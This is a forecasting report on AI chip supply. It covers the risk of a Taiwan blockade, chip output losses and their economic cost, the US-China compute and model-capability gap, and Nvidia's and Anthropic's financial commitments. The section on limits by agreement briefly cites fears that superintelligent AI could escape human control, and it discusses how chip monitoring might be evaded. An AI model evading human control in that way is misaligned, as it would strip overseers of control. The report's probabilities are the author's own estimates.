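| Kavanagh | Early 2025 | "Chinese military invasion of Taiwan in the next five years" | About 85% of experts say unlikely |
| casens | Nov 2025 | "Full-scale invasion" before 2028 | 10% |
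| Metaculus | Nov 2025 | "Full-scale blockade" before 2030 | 40% |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | Dec 2025 | China will "invade, blockade, or attack the main island" by 1 June 2026 | 1% |
| Continuum Economics | Jan 2026 | Invasion or full blockade in 2027 | 10% |
| Continuum Economics | Jan 2026 | Temporary coast guard quarantine in 2027 | 10–20% |
| Manifold | Not dated | "Full-scale invasion" before 2030 | 32% |

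### Why the figures cannot be averaged

The two surveys give the share of experts who hold each view, not the probability of a crisis. If 85 per cent of experts call an invasion unlikely, the probability they have in mind could be 2 per cent or 20 per cent. *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?* (von Sydow, 2024) reviewed forecasts from 2013 to 2023 for the Swedish Institute of International Affairs. It found that most of the forecasts avoided numerical probabilities and that none started from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before.

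The 80 per cent figure from Lin and colleagues also depends on what Beijing wants. If there were a 5 per cent chance that Beijing would try to force unification within five years, and an 80 per cent chance that it would then choose a blockade, the chance of a blockade for that reason would be only 4 per cent.

Sources can use the word "quarantine" for different events. In Continuum Economics' estimate, it could cover all of Taiwan or just one outlying island. A quarantine of Kinmen, a small Taiwanese island close to mainland China, would not affect chip production. American experts in the CSIS survey thought a quarantine of the outlying islands somewhat more likely than one of the main island, so the risk to chips is lower than the estimated 10 to 20 per cent.

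Threat scores are widely shared, but they are not probabilities. In *The EU Semiconductor Geopolitical Risk Survey* (Teer, 2026), 55 respondents, mostly from Europe's chip sector, gave a Taiwan Strait conflict 8.20 out of 10, the highest score among 20 threats. That score combines how likely a conflict is with how much harm it would do.

Averaging usually makes forecasts more reliable, as von Sydow points out, but it only makes sense when they all answer the same question.

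### Converting to yearly probabilities

Forecasts for different periods are easier to compare as yearly probabilities. If P is the probability over n years and the risk is the same every year, the yearly probability is 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n).

The 10 per cent forecast for an invasion covered about 2.1 years, from mid-November 2025 to the end of 2027, which implies a yearly probability of 1 − 0.9^(1/2.1), or 4.9 per cent. By the same method, the 40 per cent forecast for a blockade comes to about 12 per cent a year, and the RAND forecast of 1 per cent over six months comes to 2 per cent a year.

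The RAND figure is by far the lowest, even though it covers an invasion, a blockade or any other attack on the main island. Forecasters may be more confident about the next six months because they see no sign of a fleet gathering, although Bloomberg Economics warns that China could disguise its preparations as an exercise. People forecasting for 2030 may also take less care because they won't learn for years whether they were right. The RAND forecast looks more reliable for the near term, and no attack occurred in the six months it covered.

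The formula assumes a constant risk, which is doubtful here. If the US officials are right, the risk is low until the January 2028 election and higher afterwards, so a yearly figure calculated for 2026 and 2027 is probably too low for 2028.

A reasonable guess in December 2026 is a 3 per cent chance of a blockade or invasion in 2027 and 5 per cent in each year from 2028 to 2030. That implies about a 17 per cent chance of at least one by the end of 2030. The 2027 guess is lower than those of Metaculus and Continuum Economics because both came before the new US assessment. A 5 per cent chance of a quarantine of the main island in 2027 seems about right, since pressuring Taiwanese voters could prevent the election result Beijing wants. The 2028 figure should be revised after the election, perhaps to 7 per cent if the DPP wins and 3 per cent if it loses.

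### How many chips a stoppage would remove

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will make about 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. If 90 per cent of them pass through Taiwan, each week of lost production there would mean about 100,000 fewer chips. That share includes chips that start in Arizona but are packaged in Taiwan.

The table uses Nvidia's 2026 rate of production throughout. The lengths of the stoppages are assumptions based on the events described above.

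| Event | Months of output lost | Nvidia chips lost | H100e lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake or power failure that stops production for a week | 0.2 | 0.1 million | 0.4 million |
| Quarantine that halves output for four weeks | 0.5 | 0.2 million | 0.8 million |
| Six-month blockade, immediate restart | 6 | 2.7 million | 10 million |
| Six-month blockade, gradual restart over four months | 8 | 3.5 million | 14 million |
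| Six-month blockade, gradual restart, unfinished wafers spoiled | 14 | 6.2 million | 24 million |
| Invasion that destroys the factories | 36 | 16 million | 62 million |

A gradual restart adds two months of lost output because production averages half its usual rate over four months. If the unfinished wafers have spoiled, TSMC also has to start from bare wafers, which take about six months to become finished chips. A six-month blockade could therefore remove more than a year of production.

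The table leaves out other designers. Google shipped about 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, and at that rate six months without Taiwan would remove another 3.6 million. The losses would also be larger in later years. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make nearly 100 million H100e in 2028, and six months without Taiwan would then remove about 45 million.

Stocks of finished chips would reduce the impact at first. If companies outside Taiwan held four weeks' supply, they would have about 400,000 Nvidia chips to use before deliveries stopped. AI companies usually install chips as soon as they can, so the real reserve may be smaller.

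Installed chips would keep running, but their number would almost stop growing. If it had been doubling every year, it would normally grow by 41 per cent in six months. With 90 per cent of new supply gone, it would grow by about 4 per cent, leaving 26 per cent fewer chips in use than expected. A few chips would also fail and not be replaced.

Even if TSMC could run 20 per cent above its old rate after a blockade, it would need two and a half years to make up 2.7 million lost chips. South Korean companies could keep making high-bandwidth memory during the blockade and store it, so memory would no longer be the limit when TSMC restarted. But TSMC's supply of 3 nm wafers and its packaging capacity would still limit output.

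### The cost to the world economy

In its newest estimates, published in February 2026, Bloomberg Economics calculated that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost about $10.6 trillion in the first year. Its earlier estimate, reported in The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan*, was $10 trillion. Bloomberg also estimated that a year-long blockade without a war would cost 5.3 per cent of world GDP, or about $5.9 trillion. JP Morgan and others have not published comparable estimates in as much detail.

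| Change in GDP in the first year | War | Blockade |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | −40% | −12.5% |
| China | −11% | −8.9% |
| United States | −6.6% | −3.2% |
| World | −9.6% | −5.3% |

In both cases, the world loses 62 per cent of its most advanced logic chips and 31 per cent of its simpler ones. Bloomberg assumes industries that use chips cut their output in line with the drop in supply, because a car missing one chip can't be finished. In the war case, China also stops exporting its own chips, trade between China and the United States falls to zero, and US allies put 50 per cent tariffs on Chinese goods. The 40 per cent loss for Taiwan is an assumption based on other modern wars.

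Both estimates cover a full year, mainly to make them easy to compare. Bloomberg Economics thinks a war might last a few months and a blockade would end well before a year had passed. If the cost were proportional to the blockade's length, a three-month blockade would cost about $1.5 trillion, plus the cost of a slow restart.

The estimates also depend on how well companies cope without Taiwanese chips. Large stockpiles would lower the cost, but if every industry that uses chips stopped completely, a war would cost more than 15 per cent of world GDP. Bloomberg adds that a slump in AI investment could make the American losses larger than its model shows.

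Older estimates are lower, partly because they omit more effects. According to von Sydow, the Institute for Economics & Peace put the first-year cost of a blockade at $2.7 trillion, and Rhodium Group estimated $1.6 trillion a year from the loss of chips alone. Neither figure includes sanctions. Rhodium later estimated at least $2 trillion to $3 trillion for a limited conflict, using what Greitens and colleagues describe as highly conservative assumptions.

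### Do the chip factories deter an attack?

Many people in Taiwan call the chip industry a "silicon shield". They argue that China won't attack because it needs Taiwan's chips, and that the United States would defend Taiwan because it needs them too.

A Taiwan crisis would certainly cost China a lot. Bloomberg estimates that a blockade would cost China almost as much as a war, while the American loss would be half what it would be in a war. China also depends on foreign customers. Its exports equal about 20 per cent of its GDP, compared with 10 per cent for the United States.

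But Greitens and colleagues argue that these costs matter mostly in a limited conflict, when Beijing wants to send a political signal and can still back down. A government that had decided on a major war would already have accepted the economic damage. If they are right, the shield is better at deterring a quarantine than an invasion, which would do far more harm to chip production.

The evidence is mixed on whether chips would bring the United States into a war. When Kavanagh asked experts for the best reason to defend Taiwan, most pointed to American military dominance in the region. Only about half thought a change in Taiwan's status would seriously affect the American economy. But these experts specialized in security, and a president would also hear from business. Continuum Economics expects technology executives to warn President Trump that a Chinese takeover could end the American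 lead in AI. That argument will lose some force as production in Arizona grows.

China would not gain much from taking over the factories either. About 80 per cent of Kavanagh's respondents thought China would gain only low to moderate economic benefits from controlling Taiwan. Captured factories would still need parts and engineers from Dutch, Japanese and American suppliers. Even after a peaceful unification, Washington might extend its export controls to the island, according to Bloomberg Economics.

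Taiwan's chip production is a weaker deterrent if Beijing cares more about its position relative to the United States than about its own losses. Export controls already keep most of TSMC's AI chips out of China. In 2026 Nvidia's output, measured in computing power, is about 26 times Huawei's. If Nvidia lost 90 per cent of its production and Huawei lost none, Nvidia's output would be only 2.6 times Huawei's.

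Huawei would probably lose some production too. Its foundry, SMIC, uses Dutch lithography machines and Japanese chemicals, and a war would cut off both. Bloomberg Economics assumes Chinese manufacturers would have 30 per cent fewer chips in a war, even if China kept its own chips at home. If Huawei's output fell by the same percentage, it would make about 620,000 H100e a year, and Nvidia's remaining output would be 3.7 times Huawei's. In a blockade without a wider war, Japanese and Dutch suppliers might keep selling to China, in which case Huawei would lose less.

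## What does a lead in chip production give a country in security?

The United States has seven to nine times as much AI computing power as China, but the best American models are only about six to nine months ahead of China's. More chips also let a country run more copies of its models, which may matter more for security than having the best model. A lead in chips does little to keep AI out of an enemy's missiles and drones, because those need very few chips.

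### From chips to capability

The first argument for a lead in chip production is that it gives a country more computing power to train AI models. McGuire (2025), in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, reports that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. A laboratory that can't keep up has to train smaller models than its rivals, or train models of the same size later.

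More chips also speed up research, because researchers can run more experiments at once. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a US laboratory with 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese one does research about 1.9 times as fast, which is roughly the square root of 3.5. If the same relationship held for the whole national lead, which Parrack puts at 9 to 1, American research would be about three times as fast. The advantage could compound if AI models did most of the work of building their successors. Rhodium Group considers this possibility, called recursive self-improvement, central to the debate over US controls.

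Once a model exists, the number of chips limits how many copies can run. Parrack calculates that with models of equal quality, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China. The ratio could reach 17 if China spent half its computing power on research and the United States spent the same amount. Counting China's total computing power as 1 unit, the United States would have 8.5 units left for running models and China would have 0.5.

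A government could not use all of that, because most American chips belong to companies with paying customers. Having more chips also doesn't decide every contest. In cyberspace, for example, defenders have to cover every weak point, while an attacker needs only one.

The lead also depends on where the chips end up. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. It calls that lead fragile because limited grid capacity, permits and political opposition are slowing American construction.

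### How far Chinese models trail

The most careful public measurements come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre. CAISI (2026) gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and the gap between the two determines the model's chance of solving the task. A lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so DeepSeek would have about a 7 per cent chance of solving a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time.

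CAISI then looks for the US model that a Chinese one matches. The entry for the second Chinese model in the table is from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Chinese model | Judged by | Similar US model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | DeepSeek's own choice of tests | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5 | 8 months |
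| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI, cyber only | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |

The measured gap between DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 depends on the test. DeepSeek came within three points of GPT-5.5 on three mathematics contests, where both were close to full marks. On a private software test that no developer could have trained for, DeepSeek scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent.

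For the same reason, gaps given as percentages can mislead. A small difference in average score can hide a large one on the hardest tasks. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate for June, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, puts the gap at about 3 per cent in October.

An AI model's ranking can vary widely from one task to another. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, beat the leading American models in tests of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see), according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind at hacking. The most capable models took full control of the target program in 20 of 41 tasks on average,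 while Kimi K3 did so in none.

By November, Freedom Frequency's *America and China* put the overall American lead at six to nine months, with about seven times China's computing power.

### Why the lag is so short

When everyone's computing power is growing fast, a large lead in computing power amounts to a fairly short lead in time. If the leader's training runs grow by a factor g each year and the follower has 1/R as much computing power, the follower is ln(R) ÷ ln(g) years behind. The middle column below uses McGuire's growth factor of 4.2. The last column assumes that better algorithms also triple what the same computing power can achieve each year and spread to China at once, so g is 12.6.

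| Computing power compared | Ratio | Lag from computing power alone | Lag with shared algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One leading US laboratory and one Chinese laboratory | 3.5 | 10 months | 6 months |
| All US and all Chinese computing power | 9 | 18 months | 10 months |
| Nvidia's and Huawei's output in 2026 | 26 | 27 months | 15 months |

The first row fits the measured lags quite well and is probably the right comparison, since several American companies split the country's chips and each trains its own models. So a lag of six to nine months doesn't show that chips no longer matter. The gap in chips available to laboratories is smaller than the 26-to-1 gap in production, because Chinese companies have also bought, smuggled and rented American chips.

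Chinese laboratories can also train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models in this way. Federal agencies have accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, but analysts quoted in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) say this isn't the only explanation for China's progress. Bloomberg Intelligence credits methods that give up some performance to save computing power.

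In November 2026, Washington and the American AI laboratories acted against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation at the same time (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). That month, Tencent said its next model would be late, and Alibaba said its cloud business would grow more slowly until 2028 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten*). Ahmed (2026, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*) suggests that the lag in Chinese models could grow to nine months.

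If Chinese laboratories' lag behind American ones grows well beyond nine months in 2027, that would mean they had been relying heavily on American chips and models. It will be hard to tell which mattered more, because they are losing access to both at the same time.

### What armed forces need

Weapons use few chips, and fairly simple ones. If China put a 100 mm² processor from SMIC's 7 nm-class process in each of a million drones, it would need about 2,100 wafers. This assumes the defect rate used earlier for Huawei's phone chips, which gives about 470 good processors per wafer. The 2,100 wafers are 4 per cent of one month's output at SMIC's estimated 2026 capacity, and the drones would need no HBM.

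A training cluster equal to 100,000 H100s would take 196,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs, about 60 per cent of the number Huawei can make in 2026.

Designing nuclear and hypersonic weapons takes more computing power than a drone needs, but the simulations mostly use 64-bit arithmetic. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that Nvidia's 64-bit speed has doubled only every two to four years, compared with every 1.4 years for the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI. Old chips are therefore less of a handicap in weapons design than in training AI models.

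A chip lead should matter most for work that needs large models or many copies of them, such as sifting intercepted messages, planning operations and hacking. Hacking is the easiest of these to test. UK AISI and CAISI tested models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best American models reached step 28.5 on average, while the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 reached steps 17 and 11. The network had no active defenders, so real attacks would be harder.

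GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out only a month apart, so such a lead can shrink quickly. It helps a country most if it uses the time to find and fix flaws in its own software before a rival's models can exploit them.

Outside cyber operations, there is little evidence that better AI gives a country a military advantage. China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for both defence and attack, as Chan told a House committee in April 2026. But armed forces usually take years to buy and field new systems, and a model that is eight months ahead may be out of date before they can field it. A lasting lead in how many copies of a model a country can run seems more useful to them than a short lead in quality.

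### The case for the widest possible lead

McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that the American lead rests only on computing power, because China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. He concludes that Washington should not sell computing power to China.

According to a December 2025 calculation, if Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026, China would gain more computing power that year than it could make for itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. Divided among Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, the chips would give each company enough for a data centre almost three times as powerful as the largest then running. Chinese cloud companies could also start to compete with American ones abroad.

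The lag formula gives some support to his concern. Doubling the computing power of Chinese laboratories would shorten their lag by three to six months, a large part of a six-to-nine-month lead.

McGuire's explanation for China's refusal of the weaker H20 has held up less well. He thought it was a tactic to get approval for better chips, but after Washington approved the H200, Beijing still kept most of them out of the mainland.

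McGuire also blames the chip shortage for the low spending of Chinese cloud companies, but Chan thinks Chinese laboratories are short of money as well as chips. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. If money is part of the problem, China would buy fewer chips than McGuire assumed.

Supporters of a wide lead may still favor exports to many countries. Fedasiuk (2026), in *AI Exports and the Dream of a “Tech West”*, wants the United States to export computing power widely, but not to China. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends using American technology to draw undecided countries closer. Anthropic also argues for protecting the lead, though it competes with Chinese laboratories and would benefit if they were short of chips.

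### The case for keeping China dependent

Nvidia's case for selling older chips to China rests largely on software. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and switching to Huawei's chips means rewriting and retesting a lot of code. As long as Chinese developers can buy Nvidia chips, fewer of them will switch, and Huawei will have less money to improve its products. The United States would keep the newest chips for itself and could still cut off the supply in a crisis.

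DeepSeek's return to Nvidia after its failed training run on Ascend chips fits this argument. But allowing sales of older chips is a substantial concession. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the recent loosening of the rules cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times.

Buyers also become dependent only if they expect the supply to continue. The US government has changed its chip rules several times since 2025, so a Chinese company would take a risk by building everything on CUDA. The Chinese government has an even stronger reason to avoid dependence, and it can limit imports, as it did with the H200. The policy might have worked better before 2022, when Chinese buyers had less reason to expect a cut-off.

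A country can depend on American chips without depending on American AI. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) argues that such data centres help Chinese models spread. CAISI was able to run the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on Nvidia hardware because anyone can download their weights.

The House Homeland Security Committee worries about American dependence on China. It found that US businesses already widely use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap and nearly as good as the best, and it calls their distribution a deliberate Chinese strategy. The committee compares the models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which small American carriers kept buying after Congress warned about it in 2012. Selling or withholding chips won't end this dependence, because the models are already on American computers.

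### Limits by agreement

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, whose members would hold back AI development. They fear that AI far more capable than people could escape human control and cause human extinction.

One draft proposal would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit that some 2025 models already exceeded. It would also bar anyone from keeping more computing power than 16 H100 chips provide outside a monitored site. At half their rated 8-bit speed, 16 H100s would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

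Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would give up the American lead and impose costs on industry, and they say the political will for it doesn't yet exist. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months.

Parrack is more optimistic about the United States slowing down alone. He would cap spending on research while continuing to deploy AI, and he thinks the country could still match Chinese research with a fraction of its chips. This depends on protecting American models from theft and distillation, since a rival that can copy them doesn't need to match the research. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) argues that any American slowdown should come with Chinese restraint.

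Seeking a wide lead is partly compatible with seeking an agreement. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* advises extending the lead, partly to gain leverage in negotiations, while developing the technology to verify a deal. But China has little reason to sign an agreement that fixes its computing power at a ninth of the American total, and the United States has little reason to offer equality while so far ahead.

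### Monitoring production

An agreement on AI chips would be easier to check than most arms agreements because so few factories make the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a system in which inspectors follow every new AI chip from the wafer to a monitored data centre. A factory would have to stop production if inspectors couldn't track its output. Most of the work would take place at TSMC, the three HBM makers and ASML.

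The formulas that forecasters use to estimate production would also help inspectors. Suppose TSMC declares one million finished packages with eight memory stacks each, at a packaging yield of 90 per cent. It should have used about 8.9 million stacks. If the memory makers shipped it 10 million and it had none in storage, 1.1 million are missing, enough for about 120,000 more chips. If inspectors knew only that the yield was between 85 and 95 per cent, TSMC could hide almost as many stacks, so inspectors would have to count the failed packages too.

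Chips made before the agreement are harder to control. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch could trace 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them, but the sites it had identified held only 15 per cent of the total. Satellites can reliably detect a data centre above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. A hidden site of that size could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in 28 hours, so satellite monitoring alone would not be enough to enforce the limit that Scher and colleagues propose.

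Without tracking, millions more chips go unrecorded every year. Governments could start registering new chips before they agree on any limits, which would at least stop the untracked stock from growing.

As China's own supply chain grows, monitoring would become harder. Much of Huawei's 2026 output still relies on its stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), whose sales left records outside China. Once that stockpile runs out, most of the evidence will be in Chinese factories, and other countries will need Beijing's permission to inspect them.

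The main concern is undercounting at known factories, which is more likely than production at secret ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think a covert factory for advanced AI chips is infeasible today because it would have to be so large and complex. Low yields make undercounting easier to hide. If CXMT declared that 25 per cent of its HBM worked when the true figure was 30 per cent, it could hide a sixth of its working HBM.

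The number of chips China could hide from an agreement depends on how fast it expands production. If Huawei hid 5 per cent of its production in 2026, it would have about 44,000 H100-equivalents outside the agreement. The same percentage in Epoch's optimistic case for 2030 would be 600,000 to 900,000.

Both sides of the export debate can use monitoring as an argument. Controls on chipmaking machines slow the growth of China's domestic chip supply chain, which outsiders can't easily inspect. But bans on finished chips push Chinese buyers towards that supply chain, whereas licensed Nvidia chips come from factories where inspectors could count them.

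## What do investors and the wider economy have at stake?

Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to 25 October 2026 was $115.8 billion, about 93 per cent of it from data centres, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Its net profit was $65.3 billion. The company says it could sell more if its suppliers could make more, so for now a good forecast of chip production also predicts Nvidia's revenue well. When the shortage ends, revenue will depend on demand. Nvidia and its customers have already signed contracts that assume demand will stay high.

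### From chips to revenue

Revenue equals the number of chips sold times the revenue from each. The number sold is the lower of what suppliers can make and what customers want.

Nvidia's fiscal 2027 nearly matches calendar 2026. Its revenue for the first three quarters and its forecast of $130 billion for the fourth add up to $424 billion. If 93 per cent comes from data centres, that is $394 billion, or about $67,000 for each of the 5.9 million AI chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. Epoch's price for a B300 was only $38,000 to $49,000. Part of the gap comes from the networking equipment and general-purpose processors that Nvidia sells with its AI chips. Another part comes from Rubin, which brought in $20 billion in the October quarter, as Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Epoch's chip count may also be too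 low, as its count of Blackwell chips was in 2025.

In August 2026 Nvidia gave its first year-ahead forecast, predicting that revenue would grow by 70 per cent in fiscal 2028 (Gerut, 2026, *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*). In November it raised the forecast to about 75 per cent (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*), which implies revenue of about $741 billion. That would require revenue to grow by about 15 per cent every quarter and reach about $225 billion in the final quarter. Revenue grew by 18 and 20 per cent in the last two reported quarters.

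Higher prices will provide some of this growth. Gerut quotes an investment manager who says Nvidia has been raising prices by about 15 per cent to cover the cost of memory. With a 15 per cent price rise, Nvidia would need to sell 52 per cent more chips of the same kind to increase revenue by 75 per cent (1.75 ÷ 1.15 = 1.52). It would need to sell fewer if customers switched to more expensive models.

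Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in August that customers' forecasts implied that revenue would double. Martin (2026), in *What Nvidia’s Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania*, calculates that more than $100 billion of demand could go unfilled, mainly because of a memory shortage. On the newer figures, demand would be $847 billion and supply $741 billion. Demand could then fall 12 per cent short of customers' forecasts without reducing Nvidia's sales.

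Nvidia's suppliers earn much less from each chip than Nvidia does. By the estimates used earlier, a B300 contains about $1,050 of logic and $4,800 of memory, and packaging costs $1,180. TSMC therefore gets roughly $2,200 for the logic and packaging in a chip that Nvidia sells for at least $38,000. Because TSMC also sells to phone makers and other customers, its total revenue should reach about $176 billion in 2026 if it meets its forecast of 44 per cent growth. Rising prices let memory makers earn more without increasing output, and they contributed a lot to SK Hynix's 80 per cent operating margin in the third quarter.

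These companies make up a large part of several share indices, so people who own index funds are exposed to AI chips whether or not they chose to be. Nvidia was worth more than $5 trillion in August 2026. At the end of 2025 it made up between 7 and 8 per cent of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. TSMC made up more than 40 per cent of Taiwan's main index, and Samsung and SK Hynix together made up about a third of South Korea's. If Nvidia's share price halved and no other share moved, the S&P 500 would fall by about 4 per cent, while the same fall in TSMC's price would lower Taiwan's index by more than 20 per cent.

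### Nvidia's promises to its suppliers

A purchase commitment is a contract to buy goods or services in the future. Suppliers want one before they build a factory, and buyers sign to secure parts. Boardroom Alpha gives Nvidia's supply commitments for October 2025, and Gerut and Shilov give the later figures. The last column compares each figure with what Nvidia spent on the goods it sold in that quarter.

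| Quarter ending | Supply commitments | Revenue | Commitments as quarters of production cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $50 billion | $57 billion | 3.3 |
| April 2026 | $119 billion | $82 billion | 5.8 |
| July 2026 | $279 billion | $96 billion | 11.6 |
| October 2026 | $390 billion | $116 billion | 13.4 |

Nvidia has promised to buy more than three years' worth of parts at its current rate of spending. If revenue grows as Nvidia expects, these commitments would cover about two years. Some of the supply agreements run to the end of the decade, according to Kerravala.

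Most of the July total was for long-term memory contracts with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron (정, 2026, *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원*). A forecaster can't convert these dollars directly into a number of chips. The whole HBM market was worth $35 billion in 2025, so commitments this large must include higher prices, several years of deliveries and probably ordinary server memory.

The contracts also keep capacity away from competitors. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* describes this as an important source of Nvidia's dominance, but adds that Jensen Huang had apparently begun to doubt the strategy was sustainable before he resigned as chief executive in November. A rival with a better chip might not find enough memory to make it, so forecasts of market share should account for these contracts.

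If Nvidia expects to use less than it has promised to buy, it has to record a loss straight away. *Nvidias dolda miljardrisk* (Colliander, 2026) reports that Nvidia's auditor named these commitments as the hardest judgement in the audit. The auditor has to judge how many chips customers will want years from now. If Nvidia had no use for 10 per cent of what it had promised to buy, and could neither resell nor cancel it, it would lose $39 billion. That is 60 per cent of its profit in the October quarter, which would hurt but not threaten the company.

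### Who pays if demand falls

Many of Nvidia's customers are less secure. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its quarter-on-quarter revenue growth slowed to about 47 per cent, and it made an operating loss (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). It had purchase and lease commitments of $895.4 billion and estimated another $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*, 2026).

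Anthropic's $895 billion in commitments equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year. If Anthropic had to pay it in equal parts over ten years, it would owe about $90 billion a year. But two more quarters of 47 per cent growth would raise annual revenue to nearly $150 billion. Anthropic's ability to pay therefore depends mostly on how long its growth lasts.

Part of this money pays for Nvidia chips. The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn reports that Anthropic has contracts worth more than $180 billion with several cloud companies for 2.6 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, to be delivered up to 2028. The cloud companies buy the chips, Nvidia buys the memory for them, and SK Hynix and its competitors build factories to make it.

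If Anthropic's sales stopped growing, its shareholders would lose money first. If it then failed to pay the cloud companies it rents chips from, they would have to rent the chips to someone else, probably for less. Cloud companies with large debts might default, leaving their lenders with losses. Nvidia would sell fewer chips and might ask memory makers to delay deliveries, and they would have to decide whether to enforce their contracts against their biggest customer.

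Nvidia has also taken on some of its customers' risk. In August it disclosed guarantees of up to $108.5 billion, according to Gerut. Most of that supports a data-centre site in Ohio that will hold Nvidia systems for OpenAI. For some smaller cloud companies, Nvidia promises to pay for a minimum share of a data centre's capacity and in return gets part of the rent above that level. Kress said this meant Nvidia was paid twice, for the hardware and through the rent. In a slump, Nvidia could have to honour the guarantees just as its own sales were falling.

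Nvidia has announced nearly $50 billion of investments in leading AI laboratories, which critics call circular financing. Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in a laboratory that spends it all on Nvidia systems. At a 75 per cent gross margin, the systems cost Nvidia $2.5 billion to supply. Nvidia reports $10 billion of revenue and owns shares it bought for $10 billion, at a net cash cost of $2.5 billion. If the shares become worthless, Nvidia loses only that $2.5 billion in cash, but investors who took the revenue as a sign of demand will have been misled.

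Kress answers that other customers could use the chips if one laboratory cut its orders. She expects the laboratories to provide about a quarter of Nvidia's business next year, or $185 billion. If they halved their orders, total demand would fall from $847 billion to about $754 billion, still slightly more than Nvidia expects to supply. So her argument holds for a problem at one or two laboratories, but not for a general loss of confidence in AI, which would reduce everyone's orders.

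In July, after reports that Nvidia might guarantee as much as $250 billion for the Ohio site, insuring its debt against default became more expensive. The yearly cost of a credit-default swap, which provides this insurance, rose from $40,000 to $82,000 per $10 million of debt. If lenders would recover 40 per cent after a default, the higher price implies a yearly default risk of at most about 1.4 per cent (0.82 per cent ÷ 0.6).

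### How a shortage leads to a glut

Buyers who expect to receive only part of an order have a reason to exaggerate it. A company that needs 100 chips and expects suppliers to fill 70 per cent of its order will ask for 143. It may also place the same order with two suppliers and plan to cancel one. If duplicates made up more than an eighth of the demand that Nvidia's customers forecast, real demand would already be lower than supply.

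Long waits inflate orders even when every buyer is honest. Suppose a company installs 100 chips a week and suppliers take 12 weeks to deliver, so it has 1,200 chips on order. If the wait grows to 52 weeks, it needs 5,200 on order to keep installing 100 a week. The supplier sees orders for 4,000 more chips, although the company is installing them no faster. If the wait then falls back to 12 weeks, the company can stop ordering for 40 weeks. Martin found that some buyers of AI servers were waiting eight to 12 months in September 2026, while others could get certain models in about two weeks.

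The memory industry went through such a cycle after the pandemic. Sales of computers and phones had surged, and device makers built up stocks of memory. When consumers bought fewer devices in 2022, device makers used up those stocks instead of ordering more, and memory prices collapsed.

| Micron, fiscal year | Revenue | Net profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $30.8 billion | $8.7 billion profit |
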